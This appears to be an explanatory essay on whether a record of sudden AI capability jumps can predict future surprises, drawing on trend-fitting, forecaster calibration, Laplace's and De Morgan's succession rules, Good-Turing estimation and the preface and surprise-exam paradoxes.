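# Can a history of sudden capability jumps be used to predict future surprises?

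## What is a capability jump, and what makes one a surprise?

A capability jump is an advance that takes a measured ability well beyond its earlier trend. There are possible examples in shipbuilding, explosives and transatlantic travel, but most people who argue about jumps today are thinking of artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems have several times gained abilities that forecasters had thought unlikely or had never been asked about. Companies and governments plan around AI forecasts, so they want to know whether past jumps can help them foresee the next ones.

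Almost every discussion of capability jumps uses the word "surprise", often as a synonym for "jump", but the two need separate definitions. A jump is a departure from a trend line, and anyone with the data can look for one. A surprise is an outcome that a particular forecaster had given a low probability or had not considered at all.

### Measuring a jump

One way to measure a jump is by how many years it arrived ahead of the trend. AI Impacts used this method in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which searched the history of technology for jumps. Suppose the record for some kind of machine was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine scores 800 today, it has added 200 units in five years. That would have taken 100 years at the old pace, so the jump is 95 years. By this measure, the first nuclear weapons arrived about 7,000 years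 early in energy released per weight of explosive.

The jump may disappear, though, if progress is measured differently. AI Impacts found no clear progress in how much explosive energy a given sum of money bought, although the evidence is thin. The choice of curve matters just as much. Between 1637 and 1876, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven jumps of between ten and a hundred years, assuming that tonnage should grow by a fixed amount or percentage each year. A hyperbolic curve, which climbs ever more steeply towards a vertical line, fits the same ships with no jump of more than ten years. There is no rule for choosing the curve, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* openly leaves the choice to judgment.

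AI raises the same difficulty. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the field, combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Since then the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason in this way. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this was a jump by fitting eight candidate curves to the earlier data on each of four measures of ability and checking how well each curve predicted the later data. On three measures, including the index, the best fit was two separate straight lines, with a one-off step up when reasoning models arrived and a slope two to three times steeper afterwards. On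 the fourth, which Epoch built from the WeirdML V2 set of machine-learning problems, a single straight line did best. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, which may be why the new training methods helped less there. It also has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, too little to detect a break with confidence.

The gap between a score and the trend line also depends on which past results the line is fitted to. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, scored a record 174 on the index. That score is higher than the trend in reasoning models before OpenAI's Astra would have predicted. A forecaster who includes Astra when fitting the line may well find a smaller gap, or none.

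Anthropic ran into the problem with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Its staff fitted one straight line to the scores before a chosen breakpoint and another to the scores after it, then compared the slopes. The estimated speedup in progress ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 times, depending on which of three earlier models they used as the breakpoint. The company said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could have made the model look better or worse.

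Mythos Preview also divides opinion within a single field, computer security. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the model about seven months ahead of trend at building working attacks on known software flaws, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. It is unclear whether the model was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws. Companies with access reported far more flaws than before, but they also had up to $100 million in credits to spend on looking for them.

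Some measures make small improvements look like jumps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 stages of one simulated attack on a computer network, but *How good is Mythos?* points out that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already come very close to the end. A pass-or-fail score hides that earlier progress, which a count of completed stages shows.

Measurement noise can make it hard to tell whether a jump happened at all. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model completes about half the time. METR describes the trend in this measure as somewhat sensitive to which tasks it includes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by the forecaster Cotra (2026), gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6, which followed two and a half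 months later, about twelve. The long-run trend was a doubling roughly every six months or a little more, so by a rough calculation Opus 4.6 reached that level over five months early. But the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 hours to 66, which is a range from slightly behind trend, with no jump, to more than a year and a half ahead.

### Surprise, percentiles and calibration

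Whether an outcome is a surprise depends on how likely the forecaster thought it was, so a single best guess isn't enough. A careful forecaster gives a probability distribution, which spreads 100% of belief over the possible outcomes and can be summarized with percentiles. In January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance of a result below about 15 hours (her 20th percentile), a 50% chance of one above 24 hours (her median), and a 20% chance of one above about 40 hours (her 80th percentile).

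Within two months she considered the forecast much too low, and guessed that the true figure at the end of the year would exceed 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. A result of 45 hours would have been unremarkable, since she had allowed a 20% chance of passing 40. A result of 100 hours would be much more surprising. She did not give it a probability, but a bell curve fitted to her percentiles on a logarithmic scale gives it about a 1% chance. Another forecaster with the same median but a fatter upper tail could have found the same result unsurprising.

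Whether a jump is a surprise depends on what someone expected, and even people who expect fast progress can be surprised by faster progress. A recent example is the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members are known for such expectations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's own contribution to the research was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. But METR's estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall figure anywhere from 1.3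 to 3, and a figure near 1.3 would leave the forecasters with much less to explain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Forecasters record no probability for an outcome they never considered. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reprints a table from a 2016 magazine article about what AI could do at the time. The table omits question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, which were among the abilities people cared about most by 2025. This is only suggestive evidence, because the table is a list of present abilities rather than a forecast, and its author may have thought some of the missing ones likely. Still, it illustrates how an ability can be absent from the questions people ask.

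Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will be surprised sometimes. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 70% of the things given a 70% chance come true. Suppose such a forecaster answers twenty unrelated questions, giving for each a range that should contain the answer with 90% probability. On average, two of the answers will fall outside their ranges. The chance of no misses is only about 12%. The chance of five or more is about 4%, so with that many misses one may begin to suspect that the ranges are too narrow.

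Errors in AI forecasts tend to be related, because one improvement in training can raise scores on a dozen benchmarks at once, so twenty misses may reflect a single mistake. A few large misses, such as those in a 2021 forecasting contest on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, therefore do not settle whether forecasters are badly calibrated in general. Good calibration is also not enough to make forecasts useful, since someone who always gives enormous ranges can avoid being surprised without helping anybody.

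Forecasters who have no good trend to extend often start from a base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened in a chosen class of past cases. If eight of the last forty leading AI models had been more than six months ahead of trend, the base rate for such jumps would be one in five. The difficulty is choosing the class, because the rate would be different for all leading models, for only those with a new training method, and for all technologies since 1800.

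### Jumps without surprise, and surprise without a jump

The atomic bomb was an enormous jump in explosive energy per weight, but the physicists who built it had worked for years expecting something like it. They were watching the right quantity, the energy that a splitting nucleus releases. Almost everyone else first heard of the bomb in August 1945, and they were astonished, though the physicists were not, by the same departure from the old trend.

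Chess programs improved without a large jump, but the change seemed sudden to people who paid attention only when a champion lost. Between 1984 and 2018, the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rose from a strength that good club players could beat to one that no human can match. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in those ratings. Anyone who plotted them could have watched the programs approach the world champion's level year by year.

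A steady trend can therefore shock people when it crosses a threshold they care about, while a real break in a trend can go unnoticed by all but a few specialists. Because famous surprises and capability jumps are different sets of events, counting one to predict the other will give wrong answers.

### Five things one might predict

"There will be more surprises" can mean at least five different things. For example, a forecaster might use it to make a prediction about departures from the Epoch index's trend in the coming year.

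- Occurrence: at least one model will land well away from the trend.
- Rate: about two models a year will do so.
- Direction: progress will turn out faster than forecast, and not slower.
- Timing: the next such model will appear before the end of June.
- Content: the advance will be, say, a method that lets models go on learning after their release.

A forecaster can be right about one of these and ignorant of the others. An insurer knows roughly how many houses in a city will burn down next year without knowing which ones. The same may be true of AI breakthroughs, but it may not, because they are fewer and less alike than houses. Evidence that jumps occur at a steady rate is not by itself evidence about their direction, and a forecaster can't get the date of the next jump from either.

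The argument from past surprises is that unanticipated advances have been arriving at some rate, so more will arrive at a similar rate, even though nobody can yet describe them. Erdil makes a similar argument about AI, telling readers to expect "many such discontinuities" over the next decade, along with abilities that current systems lack.

Opponents accept the record of sudden jumps but argue that it shows only that something unexpected will happen, not what it will be. In their view, someone who predicts more surprises is describing the limits of forecasting, which doesn't give planners a specific ability, date or danger to prepare for.

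## How can past surprises support a prediction of more?

The argument from past surprises has three premises: surprises have come at some rate, the process that produced them is continuing, and forecasters have not yet learned from them. People often leave out the third premise, which is needed to predict more surprises, though not to predict more capability jumps. Forecasters who learn from their mistakes will widen their ranges, and a jump as big as the earlier ones may then fall inside them.

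Erdil gives a modern version of the argument in his 2025 essay. He cites a series of forecasters who used the AI of their day as a guide to future AI. In a 2013 economics paper on which jobs computers could take over, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do best at tasks whose rules a programmer could write down. Over the next decade, neural networks learned many tasks for which nobody had written rules. Between 2012 and 2019, most successful systems learned to predict labels from examples, and some economists began to describe AI as a machine for cheap prediction. Chatbots and image generators did not fit that description. Erdil thinks economists are still making the same mistake. In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years, and Erdil objects that this estimate counts only tasks within reach of existing systems. Most of those ten years have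 yet to pass, so the estimate shows at most that some forecasters still judge future AI by current systems.

The table that Erdil reprints comes from *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (Ng, 2016). Andrew Ng, who then led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, wrote that almost all recent progress was of one type, in which software turns an input into a simple response. His rule of thumb was that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. But he added that "there may well be a breakthrough" to higher levels of intelligence, though there was no clear path to it yet. Because Ng allowed for an advance without guessing what it would be, his table is weaker evidence than it first appears that people had not learned to expect surprises.

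Erdil predicts many more discontinuities. He also predicts that the difference between today's AI and the AI of ten years from now will be "just as substantial" as the difference since 2016. Estimating a probability from a record of past surprises requires a count and a rule for extending it, but Erdil gives no rate for either prediction, and he picked forecasts that had failed without counting those that held up. He bases his own forecasts on how difficult tasks are, not on the record of surprises.

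### Laplace's rule and De Morgan's extra ball

The classic rule is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened on n of N occasions, the probability that it will happen on the next is (n + 1)/(N + 2). For example, if seven of the last twelve years brought at least one AI surprise, the rule gives an 8/14 chance, or about 57%, of at least one next year. Laplace started by treating every value of the underlying chance, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. Averaging over those values, with more weight on the ones that fit the record better, has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

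The rule doesn't require us to assume that each year has a true "probability of surprise" or that AI development is an endless series of identical trials, assumptions that may seem odd. Zabell (1989) discusses a version for a finite run of trials, in which the fraction of successes in the whole run replaces the hidden chance.

If there are t possible outcomes instead of two, and outcome j has occurred n_j times in N trials, its probability on the next trial becomes (n_j + 1)/(N + t). This formula requires knowing all the possible outcomes in advance. In 1838 the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan removed that requirement by adding a category for outcomes not yet seen. As Zabell describes it in *Predicting the Unpredictable* (1992), De Morgan's method gives a known outcome the probability (n_j + 1)/(N + t + 1), where t is now the number of known outcomes, and leaves 1/(N + t + 1) for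 something new. De Morgan imagined a hundred draws from a box that had produced 49 white balls, 37 red and 14 black. With three known colours, the chance that the next ball will be some other colour is 1/(100 + 3 + 1), or one in 104.

De Morgan did not justify the rule, and it isn't obvious that the probabilities are consistent with each other from one draw to the next. Zabell shows that they are by describing an urn that produces them. The urn starts with one ball of each of the t known colours and a black ball called the mutator. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. If it was coloured, they add another ball of the same colour. If it was the mutator, they add a ball of a new colour. After N draws the urn holds N + t + 1 balls, one of which is the mutator, so the chance of a new colour is De Morgan's 1/(N + t + 1).

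The mutator can also be easier or harder to draw than the other balls. If it has weight θ and each coloured ball has weight 1, the chance of a new kind after N draws, with t colours known at the start, is θ/(N + t + θ). With θ = 2 and no colours known at the start, the chance is 2/12, about 17%, after ten draws and 2/102, about 2%, after a hundred.

The urn's formula, which doesn't require knowing any colours in advance, can also be derived by modifying Laplace's rule. Suppose there are t possible kinds, and each starts with a small imaginary count a instead of 1, so that the probability of kind j is (n_j + a)/(N + ta). As t grows without limit and a shrinks so that ta stays equal to θ, the probability of each kind already seen approaches n_j/(N + θ). These probabilities add up to N/(N + θ), which leaves θ/(N + θ) for all the kinds that have never appeared.

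For a given θ, the chance that the next draw from the urn is a new kind depends on how many draws there have been, not on how many of them were new. Suppose one forecaster has seen thirty AI advances of the same kind, and another has seen thirty, each of a different kind. If both use the same θ, they must give the same probability that the next advance will be a new kind. Past novelty therefore supports a prediction of more only if the forecaster is unsure of θ and so can treat a varied record as evidence that it is large.

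### Kinds seen only once

The mathematician Alan Turing found a way to use past observations to estimate the chance that the next one will be something new. His wartime colleague I. J. Good published the method, with a proof, in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953), which credits Turing. If a random sample of N animals includes n₁ species that appear exactly once, the chance that the next animal belongs to a species not yet in the sample is about n₁/N.

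This works because an animal taken out of the sample would leave its species missing from the rest only if it was the sole member of that species in the sample. So n₁ of the N animals would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The next animal caught is in nearly the same position, so its chance of being new is about n₁/N. This estimate doesn't require listing the species or choosing a θ. Good warned that it is more reliable when n₁ is large.

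Suppose a historian sorts the last forty important advances in AI into kinds. Ten kinds appear once, four appear twice, two appear three times, one appears four times and one appears twelve times. The chance that the next advance will be of a new kind is about 10/40, or 25%.

Good and G. H. Toulmin later extended the method to longer forecasts. Their estimate of how many new kinds will turn up in a second sample as large as the first is the number of kinds seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on. For the invented record this is 10 − 4 + 2 − 1 − 1, or six new kinds among the next forty advances, compared with eighteen among the first forty. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) gives a way to estimate the error, which here is about five kinds in either direction. The forecast is therefore not very informative, but it suggests that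 new kinds are appearing less often.

Eriksson also shows how far ahead such forecasts can reach. If the second sample is no larger than the first, the alternating sum's worst-case average squared error is at most twice the smallest that any method could guarantee. For larger second samples, its errors soon become too large to be useful. Other methods can forecast somewhat further, but distant forecasts require an extra assumption about how common the rare kinds are. A historian with forty advances on record can therefore reasonably predict novelty over about the next forty, but not the next thousand.

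All of this depends on how the historian sorts the advances. If each of the forty counts as its own kind, all are singletons and the estimated chance of novelty is 100%, but if they all count as "better software", it is zero. Biologists can sort by species, although they disagree about some of them, while historians of AI have no categories as settled. Some would call reasoning models a new kind of system, and others would call them a further use of reinforcement learning.

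De Morgan noticed a similar difficulty. Suppose a hundred draws have all produced the letters A, B or C. If we record each letter separately, his rule gives a chance of 103/104 that the next draw will be one of those three. If we record only that each draw was a letter, the chance that the next will be any letter at all is 101/102. The second chance is slightly lower, but it should be at least as high as the first, because A, B and C are all letters. De Morgan answered that a person who knows which letters appeared must use that knowledge throughout the calculation. For surprises, this means deciding what counts as a new kind of surprise before looking at the totals.

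### When does novelty keep a steady rate?

Neither De Morgan's urn nor Turing's estimate depends on the order of the observations. Statisticians call a sequence exchangeable if every reordering of it is equally probable. When nobody knows the kinds in advance, the pattern of which observations are of the same kind has to be exchangeable. In 1978 the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman worked out the form every such process must take.

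An observation can be modelled as a pin dropped at random on a line one metre long. Part of the line consists of coloured stretches, one for each kind that can recur, and the length of each stretch in metres is the probability of that kind. In the rest of the line, every point has its own colour. A pin that lands in a coloured stretch represents a kind that will keep turning up, while a pin that lands anywhere else represents a kind that will never return. Kingman proved that every exchangeable process of this sort is equivalent to dropping pins on such a line, though the forecaster may not know the lengths of the stretches.

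Mathematicians call the remainder dust, or "Kingman dust", as in *Feature allocations, probability functions, and paintboxes* (2013). In an endless sequence, any kind that recurs will keep recurring forever, so no kind can appear exactly five times. Berestycki (2009) points out in *Recent Progress in Coalescent Theory* that if any kinds appear only once, together they make up a fixed positive share of all observations, equal to the length of the dust. With ten centimetres of dust, at least one observation in ten will always be new.

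If there is no dust, new kinds must become rarer over time. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) gives a short proof. Suppose the 100 most common kinds account for 99% of the probability. In 100,000 observations, all the other kinds together will come up about 1,000 times, so they can contribute at most about 1,000 new kinds. The total is then at most about 1,100 on average, or one new kind for every 91 observations. Repeating the argument with more common kinds and more observations brings this rate as close to zero as one likes, even if there are infinitely many kinds to find.

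Anyone who expects an exchangeable process to keep producing new kinds of advance at a steady rate is assuming that some of the probability lies on kinds that never recur. This is an empirical assumption, and it is hard to check because when an advance first appears, nobody can tell whether its kind will never recur or is merely rare. Zabell finds the same idea in Richard Price, who edited Thomas Bayes's essay on probability in the 1760s. Price held that the first throw of an unfamiliar die shows only that the die has that side.

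A short record won't settle the question either, because the rate of new kinds can fall very slowly. Berestycki describes a family of cases in which the number of kinds grows as a power of the number of observations. With a power of 0.9, the rate of new kinds falls by only about a fifth as observations grow tenfold. With a power of 0.5 it falls by about two-thirds, and in De Morgan's urn by roughly nine-tenths. A dozen surprises are too few to distinguish a constant rate from one that is falling by a fifth.

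The number of new kinds found per year can also hold steady while the number per observation falls. In De Morgan's urn with θ = 1, each doubling of the number of draws yields about 0.7 new kinds on average, whether it goes from 100 to 200 or from 100,000 to 200,000. If researchers doubled the total number of experiments every year, they would find about 0.7 new kinds a year, even though each experiment would be less likely than the last to produce one. That rate would last only as long as the doubling. Anyone who extrapolates a yearly rate of AI surprises may therefore be assuming, without noticing, that computing power and research staff will keep growing.

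### A forecast from eight surprises

A forecaster who assumes that surprises come at a steady rate can use the number of past surprises to estimate the probability of more. The simplest model is a Poisson process, in which events happen independently at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ surprises a year, the probability of none in the next two years is e^(−2λ). The forecaster doesn't know λ, so they start with a probability distribution over its possible values and update it using the historical record.

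Suppose the record is eight surprises in twelve years. A common starting distribution for the yearly rate, λ, is Gamma(1, 1), which has an average of one surprise a year and treats low rates as more likely than high ones. Adding the number of surprises to the first parameter and the number of years to the second gives Gamma(9, 13), which has an average of 9/13, or about 0.69 surprises a year. The chance of no surprise in the next two years is the average of e^(−2λ) over this distribution, which is (13/15)^9, or about 28%. The chance of at least one is therefore about 72%.

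The figure depends on the starting distribution. A sceptic who began by expecting one surprise a decade, with a Gamma(1, 10) distribution, would get 54% from the same record. The figure depends even more on how many jumps count as surprises. If a critic accepts only three of the eight, the original calculation gives 44%. Whether a jump is a surprise depends on who was forecasting, so disagreements this large are likely unless someone wrote down the forecasts in advance.

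The calculation doesn't show when in the two years the surprise will come or what it will be. It also doesn't show how large the surprise will be, because the model counts a slightly early benchmark result and a transformation of the economy as one event each. With a proper count of past discontinuities, a calculation like this one could support Erdil's claim that many more are coming, but not his claim that the next decade's change will be as large as the last decade's.

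### Can anyone assign probabilities to outcomes that nobody can list?

In *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009), the biologist Stuart Kauffman objects that we cannot construct probabilities over outcomes when we do not know the set of possible outcomes. Before a coin toss, we know that the result will be heads or tails, but we have no such list for evolution. For example, some early fish had lungs that happened to affect their buoyancy, and these lungs later evolved into swim bladders, organs that let a fish hover at a chosen depth. No one who knew only what the lungs were for at the time could have listed that use and every other use that any organ might one day acquire.

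Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction* makes the same case about the economy, where people find new uses for old goods that no list of existing combinations would contain. *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012) makes the stronger claim that the space of possibilities is itself always changing, so evolution cannot have equations of motion like those physicists write for planets.

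Zabell agrees that we can have no beliefs about a species' probability before we have seen it or suspected that it exists. But he says we can still have beliefs about abundances, such as how common the most common species will be. And although we can't list the kinds, we can list the possible patterns of matches between observations. Three observations have five possible patterns: all three match, none match, or one of the three pairs matches and the other observation differs. Ten observations have 115,975. We can list all the patterns before observing anything, without knowing what the kinds are. "The tenth advance will be unlike the first nine" is true in some of the patterns for ten observations, so a forecaster can give that statement a probability.

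This answers the claim that no probabilities are possible. It does not help assign a probability to swim bladders or to a particular breakthrough in AI, and it does not show which probabilities to give the patterns. Zabell gets those by assuming exchangeability, an assumption that may be wrong if the space of possibilities is always changing.

But an expanding space of possibilities can be modelled. Kauffman calls the things one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible", and he argues that each new thing enlarges it. Inspired by this idea, Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013) built an urn model in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*. After each draw, they return the ball with ρ (rho) extra copies. If its colour has never been drawn before, they also add ν + 1 (nu plus one) balls, each in a brand-new colour. Each novelty therefore makes others possible, which does not happen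 in De Morgan's urn.

The outcome depends on whether ρ or ν is larger. If ρ is larger, new colours become gradually rarer, and the number of distinct colours drawn grows as the number of draws to the power ν/ρ. With ρ = 2 and ν = 1, a hundred times as many draws produce only ten times as many colours. If ν is larger, new colours keep appearing at a steady rate. With ρ = 1 and ν = 3, about half of all draws continue to produce a new colour indefinitely. One can calculate this share without knowing what the colours stand for. *Damping effect in innovation processes* (2021) notes that the sequences from this urn are not exchangeable in general, so the urn can produce a steady rate of new colours without any of Kingman's dust.

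Tria and colleagues found that novelty slowed in four real data sets, which covered words in texts, songs that people played online, edits to Wikipedia pages, and tags that people attach to pictures and links. In all four, the number of new items grew more slowly than the number of events. These are everyday novelties, many of them new only to one person, and hearing an unfamiliar song is very different from inventing a new way to train AI. Still, the finding gives reason not to assume that the overall rate of novelty will stay steady just because one novelty leads to others. The urn model's forecasts also depend on its two constants. If some new technology changed how many further possibilities each discovery opens up, a forecast based on the old values would fail.

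### Undiscovered oil and undiscovered knowledge

Another difficulty, according to Rescher (2012) in *The problem of future knowledge*, is that we have no way of relating what we know to what we don't. We can estimate how much oil remains to be found because we know the size of the earth and can compare the explored part with the rest. To measure our ignorance of nature in the same way, he argues, we would need a picture of nature, and the only one we have is our present science, which is itself in question.

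Rescher is right about the total, since a sample of butterflies shows how many species were seen once, twice or three times, but not how many were never seen. However, a forecaster can predict the next few discoveries without that number. Eriksson separates how much there is to discover from how much we will discover in a given time, using software as an example. Users' bug reports can support a fair estimate of how many bugs they will run into next month, even if the total number in the program is unknown. Turing's estimate, n₁/N, likewise doesn't require the number of undiscovered species.

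Zabell's reply to Kauffman helps here too. Beliefs about abundances are beliefs about how often new kinds turn up, and they need no inventory of what remains. Rescher himself sees no inherent problem in predicting that a discovery will be made, and he tells his readers to be prepared for surprises. (His case against predicting what the discovery will be is a separate argument.)

His objection is stronger against claims about how large future changes will be. Each butterfly counts as one specimen, however rare its species, but discoveries differ enormously in importance, and nobody has a unit for adding them up. When Erdil predicts that the next decade will change AI as much as the last one did, he is estimating an amount of undiscovered capability, which can't be derived from a count of past discoveries. He would need other evidence about what remains to be found, such as his comparison with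 the human brain.

Rescher also argues that major advances change scientists' concepts as well as adding facts. A historian in 1990 and another in 2026 might sort the same forty advances into different kinds, and so get different values of n₁. Turing's estimate requires a classification that stays fixed while the sample grows. Field biologists mostly have one, but it is doubtful whether historians of AI do.

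### When the process or the forecasters change

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail, and Zabell's argument can't defend it, because Kingman's theorem assumes it. The Poisson forecast also ignores order, since it uses only the total of eight surprises in twelve years. Suppose a forecaster thinks the field changed four years ago and therefore starts again from Gamma(1, 1), using only the years since. If six of the eight surprises came in those four years, the forecaster would put the chance of a surprise in the next two years at about 91%. If none did, the same method gives 29%. Pooling the whole record gives 72% in both cases.

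The process behind AI progress may be changing. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. If that estimate is correct, rates from earlier years are a poor guide, though it doesn't show whether the extra progress will come in jumps or smoothly. A shortage of chips or electricity could instead slow progress. A forecaster can give recent years more weight, but this leaves fewer surprises to learn from and makes the forecast more sensitive to the starting distribution.

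Surprises may also come in clusters. Tria and colleagues compared their records with randomly shuffled copies and found that related events, such as plays of songs by the same writer, were closer together in the real data. If one AI breakthrough tends to set off others in the same way, surprises will come in bursts separated by long quiet periods. A Poisson model with the same average rate would then give too high a chance of at least one surprise in any given two years, and too low a chance of several close together.

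Finally, the forecasters may change. Suppose that jumps keep arriving as before, but forecasters widen their ranges enough that only four of the eight past surprises would have fallen outside them. Extrapolating from four surprises in twelve years instead of eight lowers the chance of at least one in the next two years from 72% to about 51%. Once forecasters are well calibrated, their old mistakes are no reason to expect more misses than their stated probabilities imply.

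## Can anyone coherently expect to be surprised?

A forecaster can coherently say "AI will surprise me next year" if they don't have a specific surprise in mind. It would be incoherent to expect a particular outcome and also give it a low probability, but a forecaster can give every outcome on a long list a low probability and still expect one of them to happen. Similarly, a calibrated forecaster who gives 90% ranges for twenty unrelated questions can say in advance that at least one range will probably miss the true answer.

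### Conservation of expected evidence

Suppose a forecaster gives probability P(H) to a claim H, such as that some AI model will pass a certain test by 2028. They are waiting for a piece of evidence, E, which may or may not turn up. H can come true together with E or without it, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E).

Writing P(H | E) for the probability of H given E, each term on the right can be split in two:

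P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E).

A forecaster who updates by Bayes's rule will move to P(H | E) if they observe E and to P(H | not E) if they don't. The right-hand side is therefore the average of the probabilities they may hold later, weighted by how likely each one is, and it equals the probability they hold now. Mathematicians call this the law of total expectation. The name used here comes from *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI.

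The theorem rules out expecting one's probability to rise or fall on average. Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who in 1631 described the reasoning used against accused witches. Accusers took an evil life as proof of a woman's guilt, and a good life as proof too, because witches supposedly pretend to be virtuous. A forecaster would make the same mistake by raising the probability of a jump in 2028 whether or not one happened in 2027, treating a jump as a sign that jumps are common and the lack of one as a sign that a jump is overdue. If both outcomes would raise the probability, it should already be higher.

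The theorem allows large revisions, and even revisions in a predictable direction. Suppose a forecaster gives some advance a 30% chance, and news due next month has a 20% chance of raising that figure to 70% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 20%. The average is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%, so the forecaster has no reason to move now. They will probably revise down by 10 points, but they may revise up by 40, and they should expect to move by 16 points on average, ignoring direction. Another forecaster, at 50%, might be waiting for a result that will take them to 10% or 90% with equal chances, so they can be certain of a 40-point revision without knowing its direction.

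There is still a limit on how likely a large rise can be. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) says you should never think there is more than a 1/x chance that your probability will grow by a factor of x. If a forecaster who gives an advance a 2% chance had more than a 10% chance of later reaching 20%, those cases alone would bring their average future estimate above 2%. So they should be at least 90% sure that they will never give it 20%.

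The theorem also applies to the average of a quantity, but not to its median, which AI forecasters often report. Cotra's forecast of time horizons had a median of 24 hours, but the bell curve fitted to her percentiles extends further above the median than below it, so its average is about 28 hours. Once she learns the true figure, it will become her median, so by her own distribution she could expect her median to rise by about four hours on average. Upward revisions of a median are therefore not always a sign of incoherence, although an expected rise of four hours explains little of a revision to more than 100.

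### An author who expects mistakes

Someone can know that a surprise is coming without knowing what it will be, much as an author can know that a book contains a mistake without knowing where it is. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes a writer who believes every statement in their new book, but also believes that the book contains errors because readers found some in their earlier books. Makinson's real example is the mathematician R. L. Wilder, who apologized for the errors in his 1952 textbook. The 1982 reprint has three pages of corrections, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*.

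The writer's beliefs cannot all be true, yet each seems reasonable. Makinson tentatively answered that each belief is rational but the whole set is not. He admitted that this might be unwelcome, since it means the writer must change something. The writer has no idea what to change. By the time of *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), Makinson accepted that inconsistent beliefs can be rational. He also thought that, under uncertainty, going from believing two things separately to believing both together is unreliable. Henry Kyburg, a philosopher, had rejected that step in 1961, using a lottery in which each ticket will almost certainly lose but one must win. A critic can ask why anyone should try to solve a paradox if inconsistency is tolerable. One possible reply is that a contradiction among four beliefs is more troubling than one spread across a whole book.

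Probabilities avoid most of this difficulty. An author who is 99% sure of each of 500 statements should expect about five errors. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is over 99%, which is consistent with being nearly sure of each statement. A forecaster who gives each of a hundred possible advances a 2% chance of arriving next year should expect two of them on average. If the advances are independent, the chance of at least one is 87%. If they all depend on the same discovery, the chance could be as low as 2%, because either all hundred would arrive or none would.

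The number of surprises a forecaster expects must match the probabilities they have given. Someone whose record leads them to expect five misses from twenty 90% ranges, instead of two, doesn't believe the ranges and should widen them. After that, they can still use past surprises to predict that other people's forecasts will fail, if those people haven't made the same correction.

An author has one advantage over most forecasters, because any error in the book must be in one of its printed sentences. An AI forecaster may be surprised by something nobody had listed, and so has to set aside some probability for new kinds of advance, as De Morgan did for new colours.

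### The surprise examination

An announced surprise is harder to make sense of when the uncertainty is about timing. A class meets on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. The teacher announces that there will be an exam next week and that the students won't know the day beforehand. A student objects that the exam can't be on Friday, because by Thursday everyone would know that only Friday was left. With Friday excluded, Wednesday is the last possible day, so the same reasoning excludes Wednesday and then Monday. The student concludes that there can be no surprise exam. On Wednesday the teacher gives one, and the whole class is surprised.

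Chow (1998), in *The Surprise Examination or Unexpected Hanging Paradox*, counted nearly a hundred papers on the puzzle and found no agreement on the solution. In one of the first, from 1948, D. J. O'Connor compared the announcement to saying "I am not speaking now", which cannot be true when spoken. But the teacher's announcement does seem to come true when the exam is given on Wednesday.

Other writers blame self-reference. For the student's argument to rule out the days before Friday, "surprise" has to mean that nobody can deduce the date from the announcement itself. In 1964 Frederic Fitch formalized that version, using a technique from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and proved that it contradicts itself. Chow doesn't conclude that the teacher said something contradictory, because the teacher probably meant something weaker, such as that the exam would catch the students off guard,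 and the student's argument doesn't work against that.

W. V. O. Quine argued in 1953 that the student has shown only that the class doesn't know the announcement to be true. If they don't know it, an exam on any day, even Friday, will surprise them. The objection to Quine is that the announcement does inform the students, who now have a reason to study.

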